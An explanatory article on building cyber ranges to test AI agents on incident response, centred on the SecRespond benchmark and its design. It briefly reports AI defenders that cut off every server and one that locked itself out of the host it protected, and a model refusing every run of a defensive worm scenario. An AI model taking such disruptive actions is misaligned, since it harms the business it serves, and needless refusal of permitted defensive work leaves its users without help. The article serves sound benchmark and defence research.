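# Building realistic cyber ranges to test AI agents on incident response

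## What incident response is and how a compromised-host range tests it

Incident response is the work of investigating a security breach, removing the intruder's access and restoring the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced its 2012 guide to the subject with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. NIST divides the handling of each incident into Detect, Respond and Recover on its *Incident Response* project page. Preparation falls outside that cycle, as part of an organisation's wider risk management.

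A cyber range is an isolated computer environment for attack and defence exercises or tests. Some ranges are simulations, in which a program calculates what an attack would do. Others are emulations, which run real software on virtual machines. Emulations cost more to run, but Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) prefer them in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* because they come closer to the conditions in which a defence has to work.

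The builders of a compromised-host range set up a working computer, break into it and save the evidence. They then test whether an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a command line over many steps, can work out from that evidence what happened and plan the repair. The fullest published example is *SecRespond* (2026), by Wang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It has ten ranges, eight on Linux and two on Windows.

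### One breach, from the first alert to the repair

Suppose a small company rents a cloud server for its web shop. The administrator has left remote login open to the internet, with a weak password on the root account, which has full control of the machine. An intruder's program tries common passwords until one works. The intruder then installs software that mines cryptocurrency at the company's expense, sets it to restart if anyone stops it, and deletes the login records. The sequence of steps from first entry to final damage is called the attack chain.

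In the morning the administrator finds an alert from the server's security software that an unknown process is using most of the processor and exchanging data with a mining network. (Software that watches hosts and can also act on them is called endpoint detection and response, or EDR.) The administrator stops the process and deletes the program, but ten minutes later it is running again.

A scheduled task has restored it. The task is a persistence mechanism, a change that lets the intruder back in after a reboot or a partial cleanup. The intruder left two others, an extra line in a file that runs at every login and a system service with a harmless-sounding name. All three are artifacts, which are the files, log lines and settings that an attack leaves behind. The extra line and the service are silent artifacts, meaning that no alert points to them, so an administrator who only follows the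 alerts will leave both in place.

The company therefore calls in a specialist, who takes a disk snapshot, a frozen copy of the host's files at one moment, and searches the copy to avoid disturbing the evidence. A baseline check, which compares the host's settings with a list of safe settings, flags the weak password and the open root login. A vulnerability scan checks the installed software for known flaws and finds none, which is correct, because the intruder needed only the password. The repair, now much longer than the administrator's first attempt, includes removing three persistence mechanisms, changing every password stored on the server, restricting remote login and confirming that the shop still takes orders.

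Specialists describe such behaviour with ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry is a technique with its own ID. Mining on someone else's machine falls under T1496, which also covers selling the victim's network bandwidth, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496 Resource Hijacking*. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2019) lists signs to look for, including sustained high processor use, suspicious commands and outbound connections to mining networks.

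The company is invented, but the breach resembles SSH-Miner, one of the SecRespond ranges. Wang and colleagues give the agent five alerts, an empty vulnerability list and a set of baseline warnings in that range, and the agent has to find the rest on the disk.

### Recorded logs, a frozen disk or a running network

Researchers test agents on incident response in three settings, which differ in what the agent receives. In the most common setting, the agent receives recorded logs. For *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), Wu, Velazco and colleagues staged eight attack chains against a fictional company on Microsoft's Azure cloud and kept 57 tables of logs. The agent queries these tables to answer one of 589 test questions.

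Wu and colleagues generated the questions from a graph that links each alert to the accounts, addresses and other entities recorded with it. For each question, they picked two alerts, gave the agent the first as background, and used an entity from the second as the answer. SC Media's *Microsoft announces open-source benchmark for AI agent cybersecurity investigations* describes a case in which the agent spent 15 steps looking for the identifier of an account involved in a suspicious mailbox rule. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that contains the last intermediate finding on the solution path earns 0.4, the finding before that adds 0.16, and so on. This makes scoring precise, but because every answer is an entity attached to an alert, the questions cannot test whether an agent finds artifacts that triggered no alert.

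*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) requires the agent to flag the exact timestamps of malicious events in Windows logs instead of answering questions. Each episode contains 75,000 to 135,000 log records, which a program assembles from recordings of real attack procedures after shifting the times and disguising the names. The best of five models flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agent starts from a threat briefing and may make 50 queries.

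*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABENCH, which uses more kinds of evidence, including network captures, memory dumps, malicious files and phishing emails as well as logs. Its 25 scenarios and 229 questions come from public training sites for security analysts. In another 135 cases, the agent must separate true alerts from false ones. Because solutions to the training scenarios are public, Jajodia and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and renamed the files to make it harder for a model to recall an answer.

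Recorded evidence is easy to copy and the same for every agent, and the agent's answers are simple to mark against a fixed key. It tests whether an agent can find and connect traces in a large volume of data. None of these three benchmarks tests the repair, since the agent's work ends with an answer or a flag. A log database also holds only what sensors recorded. If nothing was monitoring the login file on the shop's server, the database would have no record of the extra line.

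SecRespond gives every agent a frozen disk from the same host. The agent can open files, compare the suspicious service with the legitimate ones beside it and read the business software's settings, and it must then write a repair plan. The disk does not preserve what existed only while the machine was running, such as the contents of memory and open network connections, so the agent has to learn about these from alerts or infer them from files. The agent never carries out its plan, so the test cannot show whether the plan would have worked.

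Mistakes in incident response can disrupt a running network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated attacker for two hours against 37 virtual machines with simulated office users. The defending agent could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, and was penalised for lost availability as well as for compromised machines. Against an attacker that headed straight for one target, doing nothing led to a lower average penalty than any of the automated defences. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), some AI defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, and one locked itself out of the host it was protecting.

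Those side effects would not have shown up on a frozen disk. But in a live test, the attacker and defender both change the evidence as they act, which makes two runs harder to compare. The score used by Nyberg and colleagues also measures only cost, so a defender can do well without explaining how the intruder got in.

### The task in SecRespond

The agent in SecRespond receives a read-only copy of the disk of the victim host, the machine in the range that the builders attacked. With it come alerts, vulnerability findings and baseline results from a host security product, though not every range has all three. On the *SecRespond* dataset card (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the alerts as "starting points, not complete ground truth". The agent must write five files:

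- `progress.md`: a timeline of the investigation and a working checklist.
- `intrusion-report.md`: the attack chain, with the evidence for it, the persistence mechanisms and the damage.
- `vuln-report.md`: the software vulnerabilities that the agent has confirmed on the host, or their absence.
- `baseline-report.md`: risky settings and exposed services.
- `remediation-plan.md`: repair steps in order of priority, from P0 to P3.

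If any of the five is missing, the scoring script stops before it calls the grading model.

The agent works on a separate analysis machine and may not touch the live one. In the task prompt, Wang and colleagues forbid it to log in to any machine over SSH, the usual protocol for remote command-line access, and require it to base every finding on the disk or the security product's data. They also tell it to give confidence levels where it is unsure, never to invent vulnerabilities, and to recommend backup or quarantine over deletion to preserve the evidence.

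The prompt for the Windows hosts is stricter about the plan. It includes a warning that a second, unattended agent will carry out the steps on a production server. Each step therefore needs a risk class and a label: automatic, needs approval, or blocked. The agent may not include commands that would cut off the administrators' access, and must instead describe the risk and a manual procedure. These rules make the agent plan for some of the hazards of a live network, although the exercise is written and the agent sees no consequences.

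### Three layers and twelve stages

Wang and colleagues build each range in three layers. One layer is the blueprint, a written design that specifies the software on the host, the attack chain with its ATT&CK technique IDs, and the skills the range should test.

The instance is the host that implements this design, and it must meet three conditions. Its weaknesses must be publicly disclosed vulnerabilities or configuration flaws. The attack must arrive over network protocols. The traces must result from the attack, which rules out placing malicious files on the disk by hand.

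The checklist turns those traces into checkpoints, the smallest scored items. Each checkpoint has a pass/fail criterion, a source of evidence and a link to a skill. A language model, called an LLM judge, later uses the checklist to grade the agent's reports.

Twelve stages produce the three layers. Wang and colleagues describe some of the work in stages 1, 2 and 10 but do little more than name most of the others, so several of these descriptions only state what the stage's name implies.

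1. Blueprint design: the builders write the scenario, and experts check its plausibility and the skills it covers.
2. Attack script development: the builders program the attack, and experts review the code and its authenticity.
3. Victim instance curation: the builders select the machine and software to attack.
4. Victim environment deployment: they install and start that software.
5. Victim readiness verification: they check that the host is ready for the attack.
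6. Pre-attack clean snapshot: they save the host in its untouched state.
7. Attack environment deployment: they set up the systems that will launch the attack.
8. Attack execution: they run the attack against the host.
9. Attack verification: they check that the attack worked.
10. Security data collection: they fetch alerts and scan results from the security platform, and experts check the alert coverage.
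11. Remediation validation: they check the repair.
12. Post-attack snapshot: they save the compromised host for the agent to investigate.

### Realism as five separate properties

The claim that a range is "realistic" is hard to check on its own. Splitting it into five properties makes it more useful, because a range can have some of them and lack the others.

An attack is plausible if real intruders use the same weaknesses and take similar steps, which can be checked against incident records. Wang and colleagues chose their mix of scenarios after analysing alerts, vulnerabilities and baseline results from 372 compromised cloud hosts, while Wu and colleagues re-enacted known attacks, including a 2021 ransomware campaign. Such records can show that a technique is common, but experts have to judge whether one intruder would combine a particular set of techniques on a particular host.

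Authentic traces come from an attack on working software, and a checker should be able to match each artifact to the attack step that produced it. *CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains the traffic and logs of 20 incidents, recorded during attacks on real services in containers. Five of the attacks failed, so the agent also has to decide whether the attack succeeded. But the benchmark includes only the attack's network traffic, which an analyst at a real company would first have to find among all the other traffic.

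That missing material includes ordinary users, routine jobs, business software and the records these leave. Builders can measure its effect by running the range without an attacker. When Nyberg and colleagues did this, adding simulated users raised the average probability of a false alert for each type of attack step in each time step from 1.7% to 3.3%.

The make-up of the background traffic also matters. Hürten and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise malicious traffic, but detection collapsed when they tested it on a variation of the same scenario in which failed name lookups had raised one protocol's share of the traffic from about 20% to 90%. The result shows that a detector can depend heavily on background traffic unrelated to the attack. It does not predict how a language-model agent would fare, because the classifier was a small network that read traffic statistics.

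Security products miss malicious activity and raise false alarms, so a realistic range needs imperfect alerts. Builders can count how many attack steps produced an alert and how many alerts concern harmless activity. In SecRespond, 30–40% of the attack actions can trigger alerts, and the rest only leave changes on the disk. The Redis-RCE range has two alerts, which cover the intruder's remote command line and its network connection, and neither points to the persistence mechanisms. False alarms appear in SIABENCH's triage cases.

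The last property is a realistic task, in which the agent starts with what a human responder would have and delivers what a responder would deliver. Hints in the instructions make the task less realistic. Jajodia and colleagues found that many of their training questions revealed part of the answer. For example, asking which address carried out the port scan reveals that there was one. They changed such questions to ask first for any evidence of a scan, and removed details such as the number of addresses to find. The agent can still learn from the new wording which kind of activity to look for. SecRespond's prompt for Linux hosts doesn't name the type of attack, but it states that the server is compromised, which a responder with a single alert would still have to establish.

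## Choosing the attack, the host and the skills to be tested

Each SecRespond range starts as a written design, called a blueprint, and every later stage builds on the choices made there. If no blueprint includes ransomware, for example, the finished benchmark cannot test how an agent would handle it.

### What a blueprint contains

Wang and colleagues' account of each range includes most of what was in its blueprint, though they did not release the blueprints as separate documents. In Docker-Escape, the target is an Ubuntu 20.04 server with Docker, which runs programs in containers isolated from the rest of the machine. Docker's remote management interface accepts commands without a password.

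The intruder uses that interface to start a container with access to the host's files, takes over the host and runs a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Docker health tool. The intruder also leaves five ways back in: a scheduled task, a system service, a line in a login file, an added SSH key and a second container that serves as a back door. The attack maps to nine ATT&CK technique IDs, including T1190 (attacking a public-facing application), T1611 (escaping from a container to the host) and T1496 (hijacking computing resources).

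Wang and colleagues choose the skills that a scenario should cover from their list of 52 "capability items". In Docker-Escape, these include recognising unsafe container settings, finding malicious scheduled tasks and services, and locating the entry point. Experts review the blueprint before anyone builds the host.

The attack, host and skills in a blueprint constrain one another. A range can only test whether an agent finds a database backdoor if the host has a database and the intruder has a reason to touch it. With ten hosts, some skills are tested on only one. A MySQL backdoor appears only in Shiro-Fastjson, and a hidden trigger in Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a Windows administration system, appears only in ASP.NET-ViewState. A poor score on one of these skills may reflect a peculiarity of the host rather than a weakness in the agent.

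A well-known vulnerability can also make a range easier. Wang and colleagues found Log4j-RCE the easiest of their ranges, and attribute this to the models' familiarity with the widely publicised Log4j flaw in a Java logging library. In *IRCopilot*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this advantage when they built a benchmark from 12 machines on public training platforms. Three security experts favoured exercises published after the usual cut-off dates of the models' training data. They also looked for a broad range of common incidents, and rated three machines easy, six medium and three hard.

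A model may refuse to attempt a scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every run of NPM-Worm, which contains self-spreading malware, so Wang and colleagues averaged the model's overall score over the other nine ranges.

### The 372 compromised hosts

Wang and colleagues based their choice of scenarios on data from 372 compromised cloud hosts, which they discuss in one sentence. They ran a "correlation analysis" on the data and selected the ranges to mimic the distribution of actual incidents.

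They do not explain how they picked the hosts, when the breaches happened or how they calculated the correlations. They also leave out the rule they used to turn 372 hosts into ten ranges and the share of each type of attack. Without those shares, no one can check whether the ranges match the distribution they are meant to mimic.

Even with the figures, such data could determine only part of a blueprint. It can show that an open database and a mining alert often occur on the same host, but not which files an intruder changed without triggering an alert, and the sample necessarily excludes any breach that nobody noticed. The details of the chains had to come from elsewhere. According to their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues took the techniques from public sources such as ATT&CK and vulnerability databases, and the released evidence contains no customer data.

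Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar step more fully in *SIR-Bench*. Working at Amazon Web Services, they derived 129 incident patterns from anonymised records of the company's security responders and expanded them into 794 test cases. Of these cases, 37.5% involve unauthorised access, 24.4% brute-force attacks, 22.0% misconfiguration and 16.0% malicious files. False alarms make up 40.2% of the cases. The researchers say that both the mix of incident types and the share of false alarms reflect what responders see in practice.

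The records are private, so outsiders can't check that match, but they can compare the published shares with other data. Begimher and colleagues also altered the sample. When an original investigation had turned out to be a false alarm, they replayed a real attack in the same environment so that the alarm was true. A language model then wrote variations on the patterns, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these variations because they were unrealistic or contained too little evidence.

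### The ten ranges and what they cover

The table groups the SecRespond ranges by the entry type Wang and colleagues assign them. A known CVE is a vulnerability listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, and a webshell is a script that lets an intruder control a machine through its web server.

| Range | Entry type | Operating system | Attack chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH-Miner | Weak baseline | CentOS 7 | Guessed root password → miner → persistence |
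| Redis-RCE | Weak baseline | Ubuntu 22.04 | Open Redis database → added SSH key → root login → miner |
| Docker-Escape | Weak baseline | Ubuntu 20.04 | Open Docker interface → container escape → host takeover → miner |
| RDP-Service-Abuse | Weak baseline | Windows Server | Guessed remote-desktop password → altered service → full control → stolen credentials |
| Shiro-Fastjson | Known CVE | CentOS 8 | Flaws in Java libraries → webshells → root access → miner |
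| Log4j-RCE | Known CVE | CentOS 8 | Log4j flaw → webshell → root access → miner |
| Next.js-RCE | Known CVE | Ubuntu 22.04 | Web framework flaw → webshell → root access → rootkit and miner |
| ASP.NET-ViewState | Known CVE | Windows Server | Leaked signing key → full control → webshell → stolen credentials |
| Jenkins-RCE | Business code | Ubuntu 22.04 | Open script console → miner → stolen credentials |
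| NPM-Worm | Supply chain | Ubuntu 22.04 | Malicious package → worm → stolen credentials → miner |

The entry types overlap somewhat. Jenkins-RCE is labelled "business code", but the intruder gets in because someone configured Jenkins, a tool for building and deploying software, to give anonymous visitors administrator rights. That is much the same mistake as leaving Docker or Redis open.

All eight Linux ranges include cryptomining, and neither of the two Windows ranges does. If an agent does badly on Windows, we therefore cannot tell from its scores whether it struggles with the operating system or with intrusions that don't involve a miner. An agent that assumed every Linux host contained a miner would also be right every time, although several of the attack chains involve more than mining. In Shiro-Fastjson and Log4j-RCE, for instance, the intruder also copies data from a database.

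Every range is a single host. The worm in NPM-Worm scans the internal network and collects credentials that could give access to other machines, but the agent receives only one disk. The agent never has to follow an intruder between computers or decide which infected machine to isolate first. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list lateral movement, an intruder's movement between machines, among the subjects of the intrusion report.

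They count 21 ATT&CK techniques, with sub-techniques counted separately. For example, running commands through a Unix shell, Python and JavaScript counts as three. Merging such variants leaves 18.

In another respect the total is too low, because the lists for the Windows ranges are so short. ASP.NET-ViewState has four IDs and RDP-Service-Abuse three, and every one of them also appears in a Linux range. On paper, the two Windows hosts add nothing to the count. But Wang and colleagues' own descriptions of these attacks include at least six techniques that are missing from the whole list:

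- running PowerShell commands (T1059.001)
- copying credentials from the memory of the Windows login process (T1003.001)
- creating a Windows scheduled task (T1053.005)
- installing a Windows service (T1543.003)
- setting a WMI trigger (T1546.003)
- deleting the backup copies that Windows keeps of its files (T1490)

Adding these brings the total to at least 27. The Linux lists have gaps too. In SSH-Miner, for example, the intruder clears the login log, but T1070, the technique for removing traces, is listed only for Log4j-RCE. A builder could avoid such gaps by checking the IDs against the finished attack, since a list written at the design stage easily becomes outdated as the script changes.

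### Rebuilding one documented incident

Wang and colleagues composed new attacks from common parts. The designers of SOC-bench instead chose one documented incident, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its alerts.)

SOC-bench divides the response into five tasks. The AI system has to recognise that separate signals belong to one large attack, work out which files the ransomware has encrypted, determine whether data has left the network, trace the attack to its entry point, and recommend how to contain it. Evidence from many machines arrives in 30-minute stages and includes network captures, system logs, disk images and, late in the incident, complaints from employees who cannot open their files.

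Five principles govern the design, and each rules something out:

- **Today's SOC is the standard, except that humans may only supervise.** Designers may not build tasks around an imagined future workflow, and human analysts may not do part of the work.
- **The AI system must discover how the tasks depend on one another.** Designers may not hint in one task that its findings would help with another. They drew diagrams of these dependencies, but only for human readers.
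- **AI systems may go beyond imitating humans.** The tasks specify the results and leave the method open, so a grader cannot demand the steps that a human analyst would take.
- **Real SOCs are imperfect.** This excludes clean and complete evidence. The designers plan to surround the useful traces with false alerts, unrelated malware and routine traffic.
- **The benchmark must not depend on what current AI can do.** Designers may not drop or simplify a task because today's models would fail it, or shape one around a present strength.

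Basing the attack on a documented incident removes many doubts about its plausibility, because one group of intruders carried out the same sequence against one company. The incident also includes ransomware, many hosts and a choice between containing the attack and keeping the business running, all of which SecRespond lacks.

But because this is only one incident, an agent that does well may be good at responding to ransomware, or it may remember this case, which government advisories and Wikipedia describe. The public record also lacks most of the packet captures and system logs that the tasks require, so builders would have to produce them by staging the attack or writing the records themselves.

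SOC-bench is a conceptual design, so how hard that is remains untested. It sets out tasks, sources of evidence and scoring rules, but includes no working range or agent results.

### Common incidents or serious ones

A builder who can make only ten ranges can choose incidents in proportion to how often they really occur, or choose a wider spread that includes rare and serious ones, but ten ranges are too few to do both well.

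If designers choose attacks in proportion to how often they occur in practice, the average score estimates how an agent would do on the next incident that reaches a response team, provided that the team's incidents resemble the sample. This rule can also discourage designers from favoring ingenious attacks over the weak passwords and unpatched software that responders see every week.

Frequencies change quickly, however. In the first half of 2025, weak or absent credentials accounted for 47.1% of the incidents in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*, followed by misconfiguration at 29.4% and compromised interfaces at 11.8%. For the second half, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) lists the exploitation of third-party software among its key findings. TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting* puts its share at 44.5%, against 27.2% for weak credentials.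 In the first half, that share was at most 11.7%, the remainder after the three leading categories. If ten ranges were allocated in proportion to these figures, at most one would start from a software flaw using the first-half data, compared with four using the second-half data.

The case for coverage starts with the harm done when an agent fails. A cryptocurrency miner wastes electricity and computing time, while ransomware can stop a company from working. Alibaba Cloud's *Incident response* guide rates a ransomware infection that encrypts core data as a high-severity event. None of the ten ranges includes one, so testing an agent on them would not show whether it can handle ransomware.

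An average score can also hide a weakness in a category that the benchmark includes. Begimher and colleagues' agent correctly dismissed 82.7% of false alarms about misconfiguration but only 47.8% of those about malicious files, the smallest category in their set.

Chona and colleagues favoured breadth. The 106 recorded attack procedures in their benchmark span 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques and 12 tactics, which are the broader goals under which ATT&CK groups its techniques. The drawback is that the average score does not reflect any real workload, because a technique that responders meet once in ten years can count as much as one they meet daily.

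Testing many skills in a single attack can also make it less plausible. The intruder in Shiro-Fastjson leaves eight persistence mechanisms on one host, including a database backdoor and two kinds of scheduled job. Some intruders do install several in case some are found, but having eight also lets the range test eight skills. SecRespond seems to use frequency to choose its ranges and coverage to decide what the intruder does inside them.

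### Ten ranges allocated both ways

For example, a designer could use Google's figures for the second half of 2025 to divide ten ranges among the categories. To match frequency, the designer would multiply each category's share by ten and take the whole number, which assigns eight ranges. The other two go to the categories with the largest remainders, credentials (0.72) and exposed interfaces (0.49). To cover the categories evenly, the designer would give each one two ranges.

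| Entry route | Share of incidents | Ranges matched to frequency | Ranges spread for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party software flaws | 44.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Weak or missing credentials | 27.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Misconfiguration | 21.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Exposed interfaces | 4.9% | 1 | 2 |
| Everything else | 2.4% | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an agent scores 80% on ranges from the first three categories and 30% on the rest. Its average is 75% on the frequency-matched set and 60% on the coverage set. Readers can't learn much from either average unless they know how the builder chose the ranges.

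The builder can reweight the coverage set's results. Weighting each category's score by its share of incidents gives 76%, an estimate of everyday performance, and the low scores in the rare categories remain visible. If the shares change next year, the builder can repeat the calculation without building a new range. The builder can't do this for "everything else" in the frequency-matched set, because it has no range and therefore no score.

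However, the reweighted score from the coverage set is a less stable estimate. If one of the software ranges is unusually hard and the agent scores 40% on it instead of 80%, the average for the frequency-matched set falls by 4 points. The reweighted score falls by about 9 points, because that range is one of only two that represent 44.5% of incidents. Adding ranges in the common categories would reduce this effect, but each needs its own host, attack and checklist.

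SecRespond's mix is fairly close to the frequency-matched column. It has four ranges with known vulnerabilities and five with weak settings or credentials, if Jenkins-RCE counts as one of the five. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Google's figures describe its own cloud and Wang and colleagues do not say where their 372 hosts were.

Both columns cover only how the intruder gets in. Serious incidents differ from common ones mainly in what happens afterwards, which a builder can choose separately. The same guessed password can lead to a cryptocurrency miner, a stolen customer database or encrypted files. SecRespond could therefore have kept its ten entry points and given two or three of the Linux hosts a different outcome, which would also have broken the link between Linux and mining.

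## Building the victim host and checking that it is ready

Once experts have approved a blueprint, the builder needs a machine that runs the specified software, has the specified weakness and looks as if people have been using it. Wang and colleagues name the stages of this work without describing them, but their accounts of the finished hosts show some of their choices. Other range builders have published more about their methods.

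### A real weakness in an old version

SecRespond's rules exclude invented bugs, although a builder could write a web page with one in a few minutes. Vulnerability scanners look for published flaws, so they would miss a bug that exists only in the range. Such a bug would also have no advisory or vendor update, so the agent could not recommend the usual repair.

Using a published flaw means installing old software. The builder pins the version, telling the installer to fetch one exact release instead of the newest, and turns off automatic updates so that the flaw is still there when the attack begins. The Log4j-RCE host, for example, has version 2.14.1 of the Log4j library. In Shiro-Fastjson, the agent receives an empty vulnerability list because the scanner does not cover flaws in the application's libraries, so the agent has to notice the library versions in the file names on the disk.

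Bad settings need similar care, because one is often exploitable only in combination with another. In Redis-RCE, the open database also runs as root. If it ran under an ordinary account, the planned attack would fail when the intruder tried to use the database to add a login key to the root account.

Vulhub, an open-source collection of services with real vulnerabilities, can save builders much of this work. Each service comes with documentation of the flaw and a Docker configuration that starts the service in a container. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026), a system that builds cyber exercises from written requests, used 294 Vulhub images. Of these, 242 correspond to entries in the CVE catalogue, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists 97 of the 242 as known to have been exploited. The 183 images with a published severity score average 8.74 out of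 10. A builder who picked images at random would therefore get mostly severe software flaws, but weak passwords also account for a large share of real break-ins.

A container also makes a poor victim host on its own. It usually holds one service and the files that service needs, without the staff accounts, scheduled jobs and system logs of a whole machine, so the intruder has few places to hide a persistence mechanism and the agent has little to search. A builder can instead run the container inside a full virtual machine or install the same software version directly on one.

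### A working business on a closed network

The host needs a working business service, because a responder has to keep the business running as well as remove the intruder. Shiro-Fastjson has a Java web application with a table of users, and ASP.NET-ViewState has a customer-management application with a Microsoft SQL database. If a host had nothing worth keeping, an agent could recommend wiping it without doing any harm. Before the attack, the builder should complete an ordinary transaction, such as logging in and placing an order, since a web server can display its home page even when the database behind it is down.

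Isolating the network keeps the attack away from other people's machines and keeps other intruders out of the range. A deliberately weak server on the open internet could attract a second attacker. The checklist would not include that attacker's traces, so an agent that found them would get no credit. Wang and colleagues state that they generated all their data in isolated environments.

But a host with no connections looks odd, and some software will not run on it. Acosta and colleagues left out ten Vulhub entries because they depended on outside online services. *PicoDomain* (2020), a small security dataset, comes from a network where six websites, on subjects such as books and holidays, stood in for the internet.

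ScenarioForge tests connections that should work and others that should fail, because firewall rules alone do not prove that a network is isolated. A builder can do the same from the victim host by checking that it can reach the imitation internet but not the real one.

### Giving the host a past

On a newly installed machine, an investigator can sort the files by date and find the attacker's at the end of the list. If the only scheduled job belongs to the attacker, identifying it takes no judgement.

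Teachers of digital forensics have the same problem with practice disks. *EviPlant* (Scanlon, Du and Lillis, 2017) lists four qualities of a good practice disk, adapted from earlier work by Woods and colleagues. Two concern the disk's history. The disk should show regular use, such as email, browsing, installed programs and deleted files, and the incriminating material should not obviously be the only data besides the operating system and its applications.

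On the web shop's server from the earlier example, that past might include a former contractor's account, several months of login records and a nightly backup job. It should also include a few harmless oddities, such as a burst of failed logins by an employee who forgot a password or a badly named repair script that nobody deleted. The agent then has to decide which oddities the intruder left.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that models flagged many harmless events as possible attacks, apparently because they reacted to unusual names and high volumes of activity. On a bare host, this habit would be an advantage, because the only strange names would be the intruder's. Adding harmless activity, such as a nightly backup and a badly named script, would expose the habit.

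*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's reports change when harmless oddities become more common. The team hid attacks in simulated company logs and added four kinds of innocent but suspicious-looking activity: late-night sessions, logins while travelling, bulk file operations and clusters of failed logins. In the baseline test, 69% of the addresses and other indicators the agent reported belonged to the attack. Tripling the oddities lowered this only to 67%, and tripling the total number of events lowered it to 65%.

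The baseline already contained some oddities, and nearly a third of what the agent reported there was wrong, so the small drop doesn't mean that builders can leave oddities out. Amouyal and colleagues did not test this on a disk, but if the same pattern holds there, a builder may need only a modest number of oddities.

Creating a history of use by hand is slow. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that preparing a practice disk takes experts days or weeks. With EviPlant, a teacher starts from a standard disk, carries out some activity on a copy and saves only the differences as a package. One package might hold traces of a user's habits and another several months of use, and the teacher can add both to the same disk. If two packages change the same file, such as a browser's history database, the software must be able to interpret the file's contents and merge the changes, or one package will overwrite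 the other.

SecRespond's rules forbid planting files in this way for the attack. Planting background material is easier to defend, provided that the details agree. For example, an account that appears in the login records before its creation date would reveal that the material was planted. Second-hand disks have traces of real use, but they also contain their former owners' private data.

Wang and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks lack "noisy concurrent legitimate activity", but do not explain how they produced it for SecRespond, how long the hosts ran before the attack, or what used the hosts in that time. Their file listings include command histories for ordinary accounts called `devops` and `deploy` on two of the hosts.

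### Simulated users

A builder can run the host for a while with programs that act as its users, instead of planting traces of past activity. In Carnegie Mellon SEI's widely used *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, each simulated user follows a timeline assigned to a machine. Hürten and colleagues built a similar tool, Droids, which combines basic actions, such as visiting a web page or opening a file on a shared server, with random choices and delays.

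*D2U*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, generates user behaviour with trained models instead of a script. The models learn from recordings of the order in which real people used their applications, then generate new sequences of the same kind.

In *ACTING* (2026), a platform for training exercises, the trainer can change the simulated users' behaviour while the exercise is running. A benchmark builder is more likely to want the same activity every time. SOCBED, the test network in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021), allows this by generating its attacks and user activity from a reusable number called a seed.

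The simulation software can also leave traces on the machine and in the network logs. An agent might mistake these for the intrusion, or recognise from them that the host is a test. To limit them, the PicoDomain team used scripts only for web browsing and file sharing, and logged in and out by hand. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé et al., 2021) describes a program that operates each workstation from outside, which should leave fewer traces on the disk.

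Few builders have measured whether their simulated users are convincing. Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025), in *PHASE*, trained neural networks on university connection logs to distinguish people's computers from automated devices, with more than 90% accuracy. They then tested the default user of a MITRE simulator on 14 virtual machines. On a scale from 0 to 1, where scores above 0.5 suggest a human, it averaged between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on which neural network scored it. The scores rose when the simulated users stopped for an hour after a batch of tasks, as people do for meetings.

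Most of these tools imitate office workers, but the victim host in a range like SecRespond is usually a server. Lamp and colleagues count servers as non-human devices, so a convincing web server should score low on their scale. A web server's normal activity consists of customers' requests, backups, monitoring and an administrator who logs in now and then. A builder could produce most of this activity with simple scripts, using the timing and volumes from a real server's logs.

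### How ScenarioForge checks a build

Before the attack, a readiness check confirms that the machine matches its blueprint. ScenarioForge has the most fully documented checks of this kind, although its exercises are hacking challenges in which participants look for hidden strings called flags. It runs these exercises on CORE, a program that emulates a computer network.

In ScenarioForge, a language model can help write the scenario, but it never runs commands on the network or its machines. ScenarioForge accepts a component the model proposes only if the component matches a resource in a catalogue of installed software, files and settings. For example, if the model proposes a plausible web application in a version that nobody has packaged, ScenarioForge will not build it.

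Suppose a builder asks for the web shop's server with a known flaw in its web application, a backup file that contains a password, and a firewall that admits only web traffic. The participant has to break in through the application and find the password. ScenarioForge would process the request as follows:

1. **Read the request.** It records the builder's explicit requirements, which the model may not change. The model fills in what the builder left open, such as the number of routers.
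2. **Match each component.** It looks for a compatible Vulhub container for the application and a generator for the backup file. If the catalogue has no suitable version of the application, the build stops with a grounding failure that names the component.
3. **Check the dependencies.** Finding the file requires access to the server, which requires the flaw in the application. If the model had also made the application depend on the password in the file, neither step could come first, and the result would be a dependency failure.
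4. **Check the plan.** It turns the design into a network plan and inspects this before starting anything. A plan that put the backup file on a host that does not exist would cause a preflight failure.
5. **Deploy.** It saves a preview, creates the network, starts the application and copies the file into place. If the container does not start, this is a deployment failure.
6. **Inspect the running server.** It checks that the application is listening, the file is present, web connections succeed and forbidden connections fail. It then tests the challenge itself where it can. A problem at this stage is a verification failure. If there is none, ScenarioForge saves the plan together with the evidence that it worked.

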